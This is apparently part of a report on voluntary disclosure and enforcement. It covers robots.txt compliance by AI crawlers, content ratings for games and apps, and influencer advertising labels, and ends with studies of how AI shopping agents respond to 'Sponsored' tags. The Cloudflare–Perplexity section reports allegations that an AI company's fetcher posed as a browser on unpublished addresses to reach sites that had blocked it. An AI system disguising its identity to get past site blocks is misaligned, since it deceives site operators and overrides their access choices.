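Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the first large controlled test, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. They put four versions of robots.txt on one busy website at their university, Duke, each for two weeks. The first was the site's usual file, which restricted almost nothing. The second specified a 30-second wait between requests, the third limited most crawlers to one section of the site, and the fourth banned most crawlers. At the university's request, the last two versions exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot.

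Average compliance, weighted by traffic, was 62% for the delay, 31% for the partial ban and 26% for the full ban. The researchers conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules, but the difference is partly due to many crawlers already leaving 30 seconds between requests before the delay rule took effect. The results for individual crawlers are more informative. The table shows the share of each crawler's requests that the rules allowed, and whether the researchers found a public promise to obey. Under the full ban, crawlers could fetch only robots.txt itself.

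| Crawler | Operator | Promised to obey | Partial ban | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Yes | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | OpenAI | Yes | 13% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | Yes | 44% | 4% |
| BrightEdge | BrightEdge | Yes | 28% | 0% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | No | 90% | 20% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | No | 0% | 3% |

Some crawlers that had promised to comply did not, but every crawler that fully obeyed the full ban had made that promise. In each of the two stricter experiments, 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt, so some of the crawlers that broke the ban may not have known about it. On other university sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file within a week, although under the standard, crawlers should not rely on a copy older than 24 hours.

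Impostors could also account for some of the apparent disobedience. Kim and colleagues found that almost all requests under a well-known bot's name came from one network, so they treated requests from other networks as possible forgeries. They found such requests for 18 bots. Requests under Googlebot's name came from more than 20 unexpected networks, but these accounted for only 33 of the 9,103 requests under that name. The true rate of forgery is probably higher, because the university had already filtered out visitors whose internet addresses did not match the names they gave.

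The study could score only crawlers that gave a recognisable name. The closest it came to measuring the others was its result for "headless" Chrome, a browser that runs without a screen and that scrapers often use. Only 1% of headless Chrome's requests complied with the full ban, so compliance rates for named crawlers probably overstate how often automated visitors as a whole comply.

A smaller study by Liu and colleagues (2025) was more encouraging. According to Kim and colleagues' summary, seven AI crawlers visited the test site; the six whose operators had promised to obey robots.txt did so, and Bytespider, whose operator had made no promise, did not.

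Newer figures come mostly from TollBit, which monitors bots for publishers and sells them a paywall that charges AI companies, so it benefits commercially when more bots bypass robots.txt. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3% two quarters earlier. Digiday reports that the figure was 30% by the last quarter of 2025.

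For the first half of 2026, TollBit examined page fetchers, the programs that load a page when a chatbot user's question calls for it. About 15% of those it identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 30%, which covered all AI bots. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had banned them by name. A low count for a particular fetcher is weak evidence that it follows robots.txt, because few sites may disallow it. For example, only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User.

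### Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, an AI search company, of disguising its crawlers. According to Cloudflare's *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives* (2025), customers had complained that Perplexity could still read their pages after they had banned its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with a firewall. Cloudflare then bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed, banned all crawlers from them in robots.txt, and blocked Perplexity's two declared crawlers. When Cloudflare asked Perplexity's chatbot about the sites, the chatbot described their contents in detail.

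Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests followed from a program posing as Chrome on a Mac, which used internet addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched between networks. It estimated that this program made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million under Perplexity's own name. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher stopped after reading robots.txt, and again when Cloudflare lifted the ban but showed it a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and began blocking the disguised traffic for its customers.

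Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for the traffic of BrowserBase, a service that runs browsers in the cloud for many customers. In a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Perplexity hits back after Cloudflare slams its online scraping tools*, it said the 3 to 6 million requests were BrowserBase's. Perplexity said it used the service only occasionally, for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. PC Gamer reported that Perplexity also suggested Cloudflare had wanted "a clever publicity moment".

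The two companies' figures for the daily volume differ by a factor of at least 66, and outsiders can't check either. But misattributed traffic would not explain how Perplexity's chatbot could report what was on the test sites. Perplexity's own occasional use of BrowserBase could explain it. If so, some requests that Perplexity sent without its name reached sites that had banned it.

Perplexity's main defence was that its software was not crawling. Fast Company Middle East noted that the company did not deny bypassing robots.txt. Perplexity argued that a site willing to show a page to a person should also show it to a program fetching the page for that person. Browsers likewise open links without checking robots.txt.

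The standard gives some support to both sides of the dispute over whether robots.txt applies to a chatbot's page fetcher. It defines crawlers as "automated clients", which would include the fetcher. But the only problem it mentions is that crawlers may visit a whole site, and a fetcher loads one page at a time in response to someone's question. Publishers have a different objection, which is that people who read a chatbot's summary usually don't see the advertisements on the original page.

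Fetching a page for a user doesn't justify giving a false name, even if it justifies ignoring robots.txt. A program can work for a user and still call itself Perplexity-User, which lets the site refuse it. Perplexity's best answer is that sites would then block it along with harmful bots. Montti reports Perplexity's complaint that Cloudflare's systems fail to distinguish malicious scraping from users' requests.

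Several large companies have since openly adopted the user-request argument. OpenAI tells website owners that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user initiates its visits. PPC Land reported that OpenAI dropped its earlier promise of compliance in December 2025. TollBit named ChatGPT the worst offender for a quarter that was mostly over by then, so the bot's behaviour may have changed before the wording did. Google and Perplexity also state in their documentation that their user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file. Anthropic, however, promises that all three of its bots respect it, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot*.

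OpenAI still sends the name ChatGPT-User and publishes the IP addresses its fetcher uses, so a site can have its server refuse these requests regardless of the dispute about robots.txt. Cloudflare's accusation was more serious because a site cannot refuse requests this way when a crawler disguises itself.

### The courts

A court could give robots.txt legal force by punishing companies that ignore it. The publisher Ziff Davis, which is suing OpenAI over the use of its articles, asked a federal court in New York to do this under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. Section 1201 forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work, and Ziff Davis argued that its robots.txt files were such a measure.

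Judge Sidney Stein dismissed this claim on 15 December 2025. Stein found that robots.txt controls access to a website no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, as MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025) reported. According to the passages reproduced in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* on Eric Goldman's blog, a crawler needs no password, key or special process to read a page covered by robots.txt and only has to disregard a request. Stein also found that disregarding the request was not circumvention. In a separate *Opinion & Order* (2025), Stein refused to let Ziff Davis revise the claim by adding allegations about industry practice and how OpenAI understood robots.txt.

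The decision is consistent with the standard's own disclaimer about access authorization, and it means that ignoring robots.txt carries no penalty under this part of US law. It doesn't give AI companies a general right to use what they fetch. Stein allowed claims of contributory copyright infringement and of removing copyright information to proceed, and a ruling by one district judge on one statute leaves other legal theories open. European law gives more weight to a site's wishes. Chowdhury notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to honour machine-readable reservations of rights. This raises the potential penalty, but a regulator would still have to find out what data a model was trained on.

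### Clearer wishes

Other reforms would let publishers state more precisely what they want. A robots.txt rule covers fetching, but many publishers object only to certain uses of what a crawler fetches. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has a working group on AI preferences that is drafting a vocabulary for such uses. *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, August 2026 draft) would let a site add "Content-Usage: train-ai=n" to its robots.txt file or to its response to each request. The group's documents are still drafts, and its charter excludes enforcement and identity checks.

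A simpler proposal has moved faster. On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted a draft to the same group, and Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that day that they would support it. Anthropic backs it as well. As Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, explains, a site writes ordinary robots.txt rules under an invented crawler name:

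```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

This is a request that AI companies not train on anything from the site except its press kit. Kelley's draft uses a user-agent name instead of a new type of line because Google's software discards types it doesn't recognise, so a new one could be ignored. General rules under the asterisk don't count as a training preference, so a site has to add the new group to state one.

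None of the three companies honoured the signal when they announced their support. OpenAI calls it a "voluntary effort" and plans to implement it "in the coming months". The companies will interpret it differently. Google will also apply it to "grounding", in which its Gemini models look up web pages while answering (Rijo, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). Microsoft will stop honouring two older opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that depend on those will have to switch.

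The new signal saves publishers from keeping a list of every AI company's crawlers, and a site's consent to training no longer depends on a crawler's name. But it doesn't make violations easier to detect or increase the penalty for them, and violations may even be harder to detect than before. Publishers can see in their logs when GPTBot fetches a forbidden page, but not whether a company trained a model on a page it was allowed to fetch for search. Publishers will depend on the companies to keep their word, as Abu-Fadel (2026) observes in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

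### Payment

Some publishers would rather sell access than refuse it. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has been testing a service called Pay Per Crawl, which lets a site allow, block or charge each AI crawler that Cloudflare can identify. A crawler that has to pay receives the rarely used HTTP error code 402, "Payment Required", and Cloudflare collects the money. A year later the company began testing payments for each use of a page in an AI answer, because it considered the number of fetches a poor measure of a page's value.

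Payment gives an honest AI company a lawful way to get content, but on its own it also makes lying more attractive, because a crawler can avoid the charge by passing for a person. Prices that depend on a crawler's purpose create a similar incentive. In Chowdhury's proposed terms.txt, a file of access terms modelled on robots.txt, one example lets search crawlers in free and charges training crawlers $0.002 per request. An operator that wanted a million pages for training could save $2,000 by declaring that they were for search.

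Chowdhury accepts that no protocol can prevent this and proposes an audit after the fact. Each crawler signs its stated purpose, and the site issues a signed receipt. If an operator claims to run a search engine but never sends any visitors, the record contradicts its claim. The receipts make false claims somewhat more likely to be detected, mainly for purposes that have visible results, but they can't show what an operator did with a page after copying it.

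### Signed names

Web Bot Auth makes a crawler's name hard to forge. The operator publishes a cryptographic key on its website and signs each request with the matching private key. A site that receives a request in OpenAI's name can check the signature against OpenAI's published key. Cloudflare introduced the method in May 2025 and describes it in *The age of agents*. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was signing its requests by that August. An IETF working group adopted the method as a draft standard on 1 September 2026.

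Like signatures on software packages and agent cards, these signatures only identify a party. A site can use them to detect an impostor claiming to be GPTBot, but not to identify a crawler that doesn't identify itself, or to confirm that a crawler's stated purpose is true. Their main value is that a site can punish misconduct without punishing the wrong company, since an operator can no longer blame a forger for requests that carry its own signature.

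The punishment has to come from elsewhere, at present mostly from Cloudflare. A bot that abuses Cloudflare's signals about permitted use can lose its verified status, and Cloudflare blocks unverified bots by default. The company calls the prospect of losing trusted status on a fifth of the web "a deterrent with teeth". Default blocking also deals with operators who return under a new name, because a new key gets no access until Cloudflare has verified its owner. As in Friedman and Resnick's model, this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage.

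An operator can avoid all of this if its crawler passes for a person, and some of Cloudflare's rules give it more reason to try. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has by default blocked training crawlers and user-driven agents from pages with advertisements on newly added domains, even if they identify themselves truthfully. BrowserBase, whose traffic was at the centre of the Perplexity dispute, warned in *Billions of agents, one internet* that agents will identify themselves only if sites don't indiscriminately harm them for it.

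Sites could instead offer agents that sign their requests something disguised agents can't get. In Chowdhury's design, a signed agent can read pages its user already subscribes to, without revealing who the user is, and can buy access to others. Unsigned visitors can still see the public pages, so an operator that wants only those would have no more reason to sign than before.

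## Content ratings: web self-rating, video games and app stores

Cloudflare can punish a dishonest crawler because it can keep that crawler off a fifth of the web. We can use content ratings to test how much this kind of power matters. Ratings tell parents how much violence, sex or gambling to expect, and since the 1990s web publishers, game companies and app developers have all described their own products in similar terms. All of them may be tempted to understate, because a lower rating usually brings a larger audience, but only game companies and app developers need a gatekeeper's permission to reach most of their audience.

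### Web pages that rated themselves

The Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), which W3C published in 1996, was a format for content labels that browsers could read. It left the choice of vocabulary to others. The best-known vocabulary, RSACi, came from the Recreational Software Advisory Council, which US software companies had set up in 1994 to rate computer games. A site's owner answered a questionnaire and received a tag to paste into the site's pages. The part with the ratings looked like this:

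```
(n 0 s 0 v 3 l 1)
```

A page with this tag has no nudity (n) or sex (s), violence (v) at level 3 and bad language (l) at level 1, on scales from 0 to 4. Parents could set a maximum for each scale in Internet Explorer, which then blocked pages rated above it.

Only a small minority of sites ever added a label. If, say, 2% of sites had one, a parent who blocked unlabelled pages would lose 98% of the web, and a parent who allowed them would let in most of what the filter was meant to stop. Internet Explorer's filter blocked unlabelled pages by default, which gave families a good reason to turn it off. With few families filtering, a label brought a harmless site hardly any extra visitors, so such sites had little reason to add one. Because most harmless sites had no label, parents couldn't treat a missing label as a bad sign, the way buyers in Milgrom's model would.

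RSACi's violence scale took little account of context, so a war report could score as high as a violent game, and many news organisations declined to rate their reporting. The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), which took over RSACi in 1999, introduced more detailed descriptors and let sites declare a context such as art, but labels remained rare, and ICRA shut down in October 2010. Pornographic sites did not need to lie about their content because they could leave the label off, and ICRA had no power to keep them off the web either way.

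### Games that need a rating to reach the shops

The Entertainment Software Rating Board (ESRB) also dates from 1994, when the US games industry founded it after congressional hearings on violent games. No federal law requires a game to have a rating, but Sony, Microsoft and Nintendo don't allow unrated games on their consoles, and most large US retailers don't stock them. Most retailers also refuse games that the ESRB rates Adults Only (18 and over), so publishers try to stay within the next category down, Mature (17 and over).

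*Beneath the label* (Xiao, 2023) describes how the ESRB rates a boxed game. The publisher supplies most of the information by filling in a questionnaire and submitting a video of all the relevant content. At least three trained raters then recommend a rating, and the ESRB chooses the label. Testers may play the game after its release, and the ESRB can fine a publisher up to $1 million for failing to disclose content. Its European counterpart, PEGI, examines the game itself and can fine publishers up to €500,000.

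Raters can still miss what a publisher leaves out, as happened with *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*. Its developer, Rockstar Games, had planned more sexual content but cut it back to avoid an Adults Only rating. Rockstar disabled one interactive sex scene without deleting it and did not disclose it to the ESRB. The game went on sale in October 2004 with a Mature rating. In June 2005 hobbyists who modify games found the scene and released a program called "Hot Coffee" that unlocked it.

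On 20 July 2005 the ESRB changed the rating of Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas to Adults Only because of a hidden sex scene. Large retailers stopped selling the game, and Rockstar's parent company, Take-Two, stopped production until it had a version without the scene. Returned copies cost Take-Two $24.5 million, more than 24 times the largest fine the ESRB can impose today. The FTC had brought no case over a P3P policy, but it did bring one against Take-Two and Rockstar. Under the 2006 settlement, the companies faced penalties only for future misrepresentation.

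Retailers therefore imposed most of the punishment after hobbyists found the scene. The ESRB responded to the discovery by publicly changing the game's rating, which gave every shop the same reason to act on the same day. Take-Two also had a lot to lose, because it had already manufactured and shipped the discs and could hardly sell a famous game under a different name. The risk of such a loss gives publishers a strong reason to disclose, even though the ESRB's own checks would probably have missed the scene. A bill that failed in Congress in 2006 would have made the ESRB play the games it rated, but ordinary play would not have revealed a disabled scene. The ESRB instead began requiring publishers to disclose locked content as well.

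### Ratings that come straight from a questionnaire

App stores receive too many products for this kind of review. *QwenSafe* (Denipitiyage, Seneviratne and Seneviratne, 2026) cites averages of 1,863 new apps a day on Apple's App Store and 1,617 on Google Play. In 2013 the ESRB, PEGI and rating boards from other countries formed the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC) to rate digital products automatically. A developer answers one questionnaire about content such as violence, sex, drugs and gambling, and IARC's software turns the answers into a rating for each region. Google Play uses this system.

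Apple uses its own questionnaire to ask whether an app contains each kind of content and how intense that content is. In 2025 it replaced its 12+ and 17+ ratings with 13+, 16+ and 18+, and added questions on subjects such as medical information. *Apple is adding new App Store age ratings* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that Apple is now adding labels for dating and location sharing, and that any app with dating features will automatically be rated 18+.

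The stores do some checking. Apple says that people review every app before publication. Google relies more on automated screening and warns developers that it may remove apps with false answers. But a rating can look wrong even when nobody has lied, because the stores use different questionnaires. In Australia, *The Sims FreePlay* had an adults-only rating on Google Play for simulated gambling and a 15+ rating on Apple's store for sexual content and alcohol, among other things.

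### How often developers understate

In *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (2025), Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues trained a model to predict a Google Play game's rating from its description, icon and screenshots. They examined 350 games that the model rated at least two steps higher than the developer had, and judged that 62 were probably under-rated. Some were gambling or shooting games rated for general audiences. By the time the researchers wrote up the study, 20 of the 62 had a higher rating and 14 had disappeared from the store. These changes support their judgement, although developers also withdraw games for other reasons. The researchers found similar problems in nine apps with Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which is supposed to involve expert review.

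These figures can't show how common under-rating is, because the researchers looked only at suspicious games. *Detecting and Characterising Mobile App Metamorphosis in Google Play Store* (2024) has the same limitation. It found gun-violence icons on 14 of 26 games that had moved from Australia's M rating down to PG.

*QwenSafe* used a broader sample of 981 popular iPhone apps, collected in 2023. In 9.37% of them, including 21 apps rated 4+, Apple's lowest category, its model flagged content that the developer had not declared. The true rate could be higher, because the model detected only about half of the content that developers did declare, or lower, because some of its flags may be mistakes.

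A government audit produced a much smaller number. Singapore's media regulator, IMDA, tested more than 7,000 apps from five stores between April and December 2025. AsiaOne's *IMDA audits 7,000 apps, flags 65 harmful and 24 wrongly age-rated ones* (2026) calls the method mystery-shopper testing. *Nudification, murder- and gambling-themed apps flagged in IMDA’s first app store audit* (Koh, 2026) reports that 24 apps, about 0.3%, lacked the 18+ rating that the stores' own rules required. The stores corrected those ratings and removed another 65 apps as objectionable.

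The low rate is weak evidence of honesty, because most apps contain nothing unsuitable for children and their developers have no reason to lie. If 300 of the 7,000 apps deserved an 18+ rating, for example, the 24 would be 8% of the apps whose developers had a reason to lie.

### One warning, with and without reviewers

Loot boxes, which are in-game purchases with random contents, allow a closer comparison of the designs. The ESRB, PEGI and IARC all adopted the same warning for them, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". Xiao found that the ESRB and PEGI agreed on 26 of the 31 games that both had a fair chance to label. On Google Play, where the warning depends on the developer's answers, only 29 of 100 popular games with loot boxes displayed it. Xiao confirmed that the other 71 contained loot boxes by playing them.

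The gap overstates the benefit of review. Two boards can agree and both be wrong. IARC also replied that games rated before February 2022 didn't need the warning, so many of the 71 developers may never have answered a question about loot boxes. Still, IARC added the warning to 79 of the 84 games that Xiao reported, but declined to add it to other old games. For instance, it labelled the English version of *Castle Clash* and left the game's 14 other listings on the store unlabelled.

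Human reviewers also missed the loot boxes in *Genshin Impact*, one of the world's highest-earning games, even though the game is built around them. Its publisher did not declare them to the ESRB, the ESRB's raters did not notice them, and the game went without a loot-box warning for more than two years. The ESRB explained that its testing after release had concentrated on content that could affect the age rating, which loot boxes don't. Shops had no reason to refuse a game over this warning, and nobody had ever complained to the ESRB about a missing one. The ESRB had the same power over publishers as in the Hot Coffee case, but was under little pressure to use it.

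### Stores that earn from the apps they police

Apple and Google can exclude any app from their stores, but that power may not be enough to produce accurate ratings. Both companies take a commission on many in-app purchases and sell advertising to developers, so excluding a popular app costs them money.

In the UK, the games industry's trade body told companies to disclose loot boxes from July 2024. For *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*, Xiao and Lund (2025) checked the 100 highest-earning iPhone games before and after that date. Only 23.5% of the games with loot boxes disclosed them. In June 2024, the researchers had sent Apple and the trade body evidence about specific games and asked for stricter enforcement. Every game that didn't meet the rules before they took effect still didn't meet them months later. Apple had the evidence and the power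 to remove the games, so neither poor detection nor a lack of authority can explain the result.

The US advocacy group Tech Transparency Project reports a more serious failure in *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026). It tested "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photos. Both stores ban these apps. The group opened four accounts for a fictional 13-year-old boy, searched for terms such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and tried the first 15 results on AI-generated pictures of women. The accounts could download 135 apps that produced nude images. Two accounts had parental controls that limited them to apps rated suitable for 13-year-olds. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps on Apple and Google Teen Accounts* (2026), these controls still let through 24 of the apps on Apple's store and 51 on Google's.

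The 135 apps had earned $3.9 billion, although much of this probably came from ordinary photo and video editing. Both stores showed ads for nudify apps to the boy's accounts. Apple blamed developers who add forbidden features after its review and announced stricter rules three days after the group contacted it. Google suspended apps that violated its rules.

Banning an app also weakens the incentive to rate it honestly. A developer who admits that an app undresses people can't get it into the store. Concealing this can earn the developer money until the store notices and removes the app, which leaves the developer no worse off than honesty would have. Rockstar could avoid the Adults Only rating by deleting one scene and selling the rest of the game, but the developer of a nudify app has little to sell without the forbidden feature. To deter that developer, a store would have to impose a further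 loss, such as withholding past earnings or closing the developer's account. Closing the account works only if the developer can't easily open another.

Ordinary retailers also profit from what they stock, but they removed *San Andreas*. One difference is that an outside board had announced the new rating, so a shop that kept selling the game would have visibly defied the board. Apple and Google mostly judge their own listings, and parents seldom learn that a rating is wrong. The ESRB isn't wholly independent, since an industry association founded it, but it doesn't take a share of each game's sales.

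### When the law holds the store responsible

Compliance has been better where a law supports the store's rules. Apple requires games everywhere to disclose the odds of winning each item in a loot box. In 2021, 64% of the top UK iPhone games with loot boxes did so, compared with 95.6% in an earlier study of mainland China, where the law requires it. South Korea introduced a similar law in March 2024 and enforces it actively. *Better than industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Park, 2025) found that 84.4% of top iPhone games with loot boxes there disclosed their odds. Apple could exclude games from its store in both the UK and South Korea, so that power cannot explain the difference. The studies covered different years and countries, which makes the comparison imperfect, but it suggests that companies respond to the likelihood of enforcement.

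Singapore has gone further by making the stores responsible. Digital Policy Alert's *Obligations under code of practice for online safety for app distribution services* describes requirements that stores review apps before release and be able to act against developers who break the rules. IMDA says it will hold the stores responsible for applying age ratings accurately and consistently. A regulator can find Apple, Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Samsung far more easily than an anonymous foreign developer. In the United States, members of Congress and state lawmakers also want to give app stores more responsibility for checking ages.

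These laws make accurate ratings more important. In Singapore, the designated stores have had to check users' ages since 1 April 2026, using identity documents, credit cards, face scans or patterns of use, according to the country's digital ministry (MDDI, 2026). An 18+ rating used to keep out few young users, because children could often get past it. Once age checks work, it keeps out nearly all of them, so a developer gains more by understating an app's rating. A false 13+ rating also defeats the age check, since a store that has correctly identified a 13-year-old will still let the child download the app.

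## Disclosures that cost the discloser: advertising and AI-made content

An advertising label means that someone paid for the content, and an AI label means that software made some or all of it. Neither usually helps the provider, so readers can generally believe the labels they see, but providers leave labels off. If people trust a labelled post less, an honest advertiser loses part of the effect it paid for, and leaving the label off avoids that loss unless somebody finds out.

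Most research on hidden advertising concerns influencers, who earn money by promoting products to their social media followers. The FTC requires them to clearly disclose any payment, and EU consumer law has a similar rule.

### What a missing label tells a follower

Ershov, He and Seiler (2025), in *How Much Influencer Marketing is Undisclosed?*, studied more than 100 million Twitter posts from 2014 to 2021 that mentioned any of 268 popular brands. Only 773,393 carried a disclosure such as "#ad". To find hidden advertisements among the rest, they trained software to distinguish the language of disclosed advertisements from ordinary conversation, then corrected its counts for its known error rate. They estimate that brands had paid for 18.8% of the unlabelled posts, or about 19 million, and that 96% of paid posts therefore had no label.

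The estimate assumes that hidden advertisements use the same language as disclosed ones. But when the researchers deliberately biased the software towards undercounting, the estimated unlabelled share was still 82%.

Buyers in Milgrom's model would assume that an unlabelled post was an advertisement. Followers who did so here would be wrong about four times in five, and an author whom nobody paid cannot prove it. About 19.4% of all posts in this sample were advertisements, compared with 18.8% of unlabelled ones, so followers could learn almost nothing from a missing label. A brand that added the label, however, let followers know for certain that the post was an advertisement, when they would otherwise have had reason to put the chance at about one in five.

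When more advertisers label their advertisements, hiding them can become more attractive to those who still do it. If half of the hidden advertisements had carried a label, only about 10% of the remaining unlabelled posts would have been advertisements, and followers would have had more reason to trust those posts. Followers also can't reliably spot unlabelled advertisements themselves. When the researchers removed the hashtags from disclosed advertisements and showed them to Twitter users, 34% failed to recognise them as sponsored.

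### How often promoters disclose

The European Commission and consumer authorities in 22 EU countries, Norway and Iceland checked the posts of 576 influencers. According to ICPEN's *Investigation of the Commission and consumer authorities*, which reproduces the Commission's announcement, 97% had posted commercial content but only 20% systematically disclosed it. The other 80% include people who disclosed some of the time. CDE Almería's *Only 1 in 5 influencers consistently disclose their advertising content on social media* adds that 38% did not use the platforms' own labels, such as Instagram's "paid partnership", and that some of those influencers used vaguer wording or just thanked the brand. De La Feld (2024) reported that national authorities planned to contact 358 of the influencers for further investigation.

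Affiliate links, which pay a commission when a viewer clicks and buys something, are easier to study because the payment leaves traces in the link. Sun, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Trust to Transactions*, found such links in about 147,000 of 2 million YouTube videos from 2015 to 2024. Of the English-language videos with these links, 54% disclosed nothing and only 12% had a disclosure that clearly met the FTC's standard. Many of the rest didn't make clear which links paid a commission, or used the words "affiliate link" without explaining that the creator earned money. The researchers read only written text, so they would have missed spoken disclosures.

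Compliance was much higher, at 62%, in a sample of videos from YouTube's Shopping section. YouTube runs that affiliate programme, so it knows which links pay and adds an "Earns commission" tag itself. The rate is high partly because the researchers counted this tag as a clear disclosure, and creators who join the programme may differ from others. But more than half of the affiliate videos in the sample contained only YouTube's own affiliate links, so many creators seem willing to accept a label that somebody else writes.

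Creators who label their own posts have faced little risk of punishment from the FTC, which learns of hidden advertising mainly through complaints. Ershov and colleagues report that, as of early 2025, the FTC had never fined an influencer, and most brands it caught had settled without paying anything. The exception was Teami, a tea and skincare company, which paid $1 million, roughly the price of four posts by a celebrity. For the average brand in their study, the share of paid posts not disclosed as ads fell only from 98.4% in 2014 to 94.4% in 2021, although the FTC tightened its guidance several times. After the FTC said in 2019 that disclosures should come at the beginning of a post, only nine of the 268 brands clearly changed where they put them.

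Direct warnings have worked better than guidance. *Regulatory warnings and endorsement disclosures on social media* examined nearly 150,000 Instagram posts and found that influencers disclosed more after receiving an FTC notice. Other influencers under the FTC's jurisdiction also disclosed more, presumably because they thought a penalty was more likely.

### Germany's stricter rules

In October 2016 German media regulators clarified that advertising rules applied to social media, and court cases and fines followed in 2017. Spain had no such rules. *The Effects of Advertising Disclosure Regulations on Social Media* (Ershov and Mitchell, 2025) uses Spanish Instagram influencers as a comparison group to estimate what the German rules changed.

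German influencers disclosed more, but they also posted 12% more sponsored content. Rotman Insights Hub's *When ad transparency backfires* reports that hidden advertising increased too, with the share of unlabelled posts that were probably advertisements rising by 10%. Followers responded with fewer likes and comments.

In an earlier draft, Ershov and Mitchell (2021) offer a model that could explain this. In the model, labels make followers less suspicious of unlabelled posts, so hidden advertisements get more attention than before. If that gain outweighs the loss on labelled posts, influencers publish more advertising in total. Likes for hidden advertisements rose relative to likes for ordinary posts, which fits the model. Mitchell also suggests a simpler explanation, that advertisers buy more labelled advertisements because each one gets less attention.

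The researchers' software classified posts by their words without analyzing the pictures, so it must have misclassified some. Such mistakes would produce the result only if they became more common in Germany than in Spain. Followers did see many more labels, so the study doesn't show that disclosure rules are useless.

Mitchell would prefer to let brands choose whether to join a disclosure scheme, though nobody has tested the idea. Established companies would join so that followers could trust their unlabelled praise, since members would face a penalty for breaking the rules. Brands that stayed out would avoid fines by openly declaring that they did not follow the rules, so the regulator would have to police only members.

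### Whether the label really lowers engagement

The evidence on whether labels reduce an advertisement's effect is mixed. The influencers who received FTC notices lost likes and comments as they disclosed more. *A meta-analysis of the effects of disclosing sponsored content* (2020) combined 61 papers and found that disclosure lowered people's opinion of the brand and made them find the message less credible.

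*Study: Disclosure doesn't damage social media ads* (Stronach, 2026) describes an analysis of 583,000 sponsored Instagram posts, published by the analytics company HypeAuditor and a British influencer-marketing trade body. Posts tagged "#ad" received more likes and comments on average than those without a disclosure hashtag. Creators who disclose may be more professional or have more loyal followers, so the comparison can't establish how adding the tag would affect a given creator's engagement. Stronach also cites a broader review, *Influencer marketing effectiveness* (Pan, Blut and colleagues, 2024), which found no significant direct effect of disclosure on marketing outcomes.

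Disclosure may therefore do creators little harm on average, and the harm may vary with the product and the audience. But a creator who believes that a label will put followers off has the same reason to omit it whether or not that is true.

### Paid links and search engines

Websites also sell links to each other. Search engines treat a link as a sign that the page it leads to is worth visiting, so buying links can move a site up the results. Google asks sites to mark paid links in the page's code with `rel="sponsored"`, introduced in 2019, or the older `rel="nofollow"`. Visitors don't see the mark, but Google generally gives a marked link no credit in its rankings, so a seller who marks a link removes much of what many buyers want to pay for.

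Leaving the mark off breaks Google's spam rules, and Google may lower the ranking of either site or drop it from the results. In February 2011, Google pushed the retailer J. C. Penney far down its results after *The New York Times* found thousands of apparently paid links to the company's site. Penney denied authorising them.

Unlike a consumer regulator, Google can look for suspicious patterns across the whole web, and it controls the traffic that the link buyer hopes to gain. It can also ignore links it distrusts without proving that anyone paid, which makes hiding a payment less rewarding as well as riskier. But its checks are far from complete, and in the Penney case a newspaper had to point out the links.

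### How AI agents respond to a "sponsored" tag

When an AI agent shops for someone, the agent reads the advertising label instead of the person. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock online shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four, and had AI models choose one to buy. They generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight types of product, such as toothpaste and washing machines. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied prices, ratings and tags to separate the effect of a tag from the quality of the product carrying it.

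The "Sponsored" tag made all three models in the main experiment less likely to choose a product. If a model would otherwise choose a product 10% of the time, the tag reduced this to 8.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 8.0% for GPT-4.1 and 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An "Overall Pick" tag, the shop's own recommendation, raised the same 10% to 24.3%, 19.9% and 42.6% respectively. The "Sponsored" tag still reduced selection when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of product data, which is how agents are likely to receive listings through a protocol.

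*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) found a larger penalty when five models chose between two tools, one of which had a more promotional description. A "Sponsored" label on that tool reduced its share of choices by 26 to 34 percentage points for four of the models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The label hardly changed the choices of the fifth, DeepSeek-V3. For two products otherwise equally likely to be chosen, the estimates from Allouah and colleagues would imply a drop of only 3 to 7 points. Newer models may penalize the label more, but the difference could also come from Wang's design. This part of the study was exploratory, and it used three consumer categories in which promotional wording had worked especially well.

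### What a seller should do

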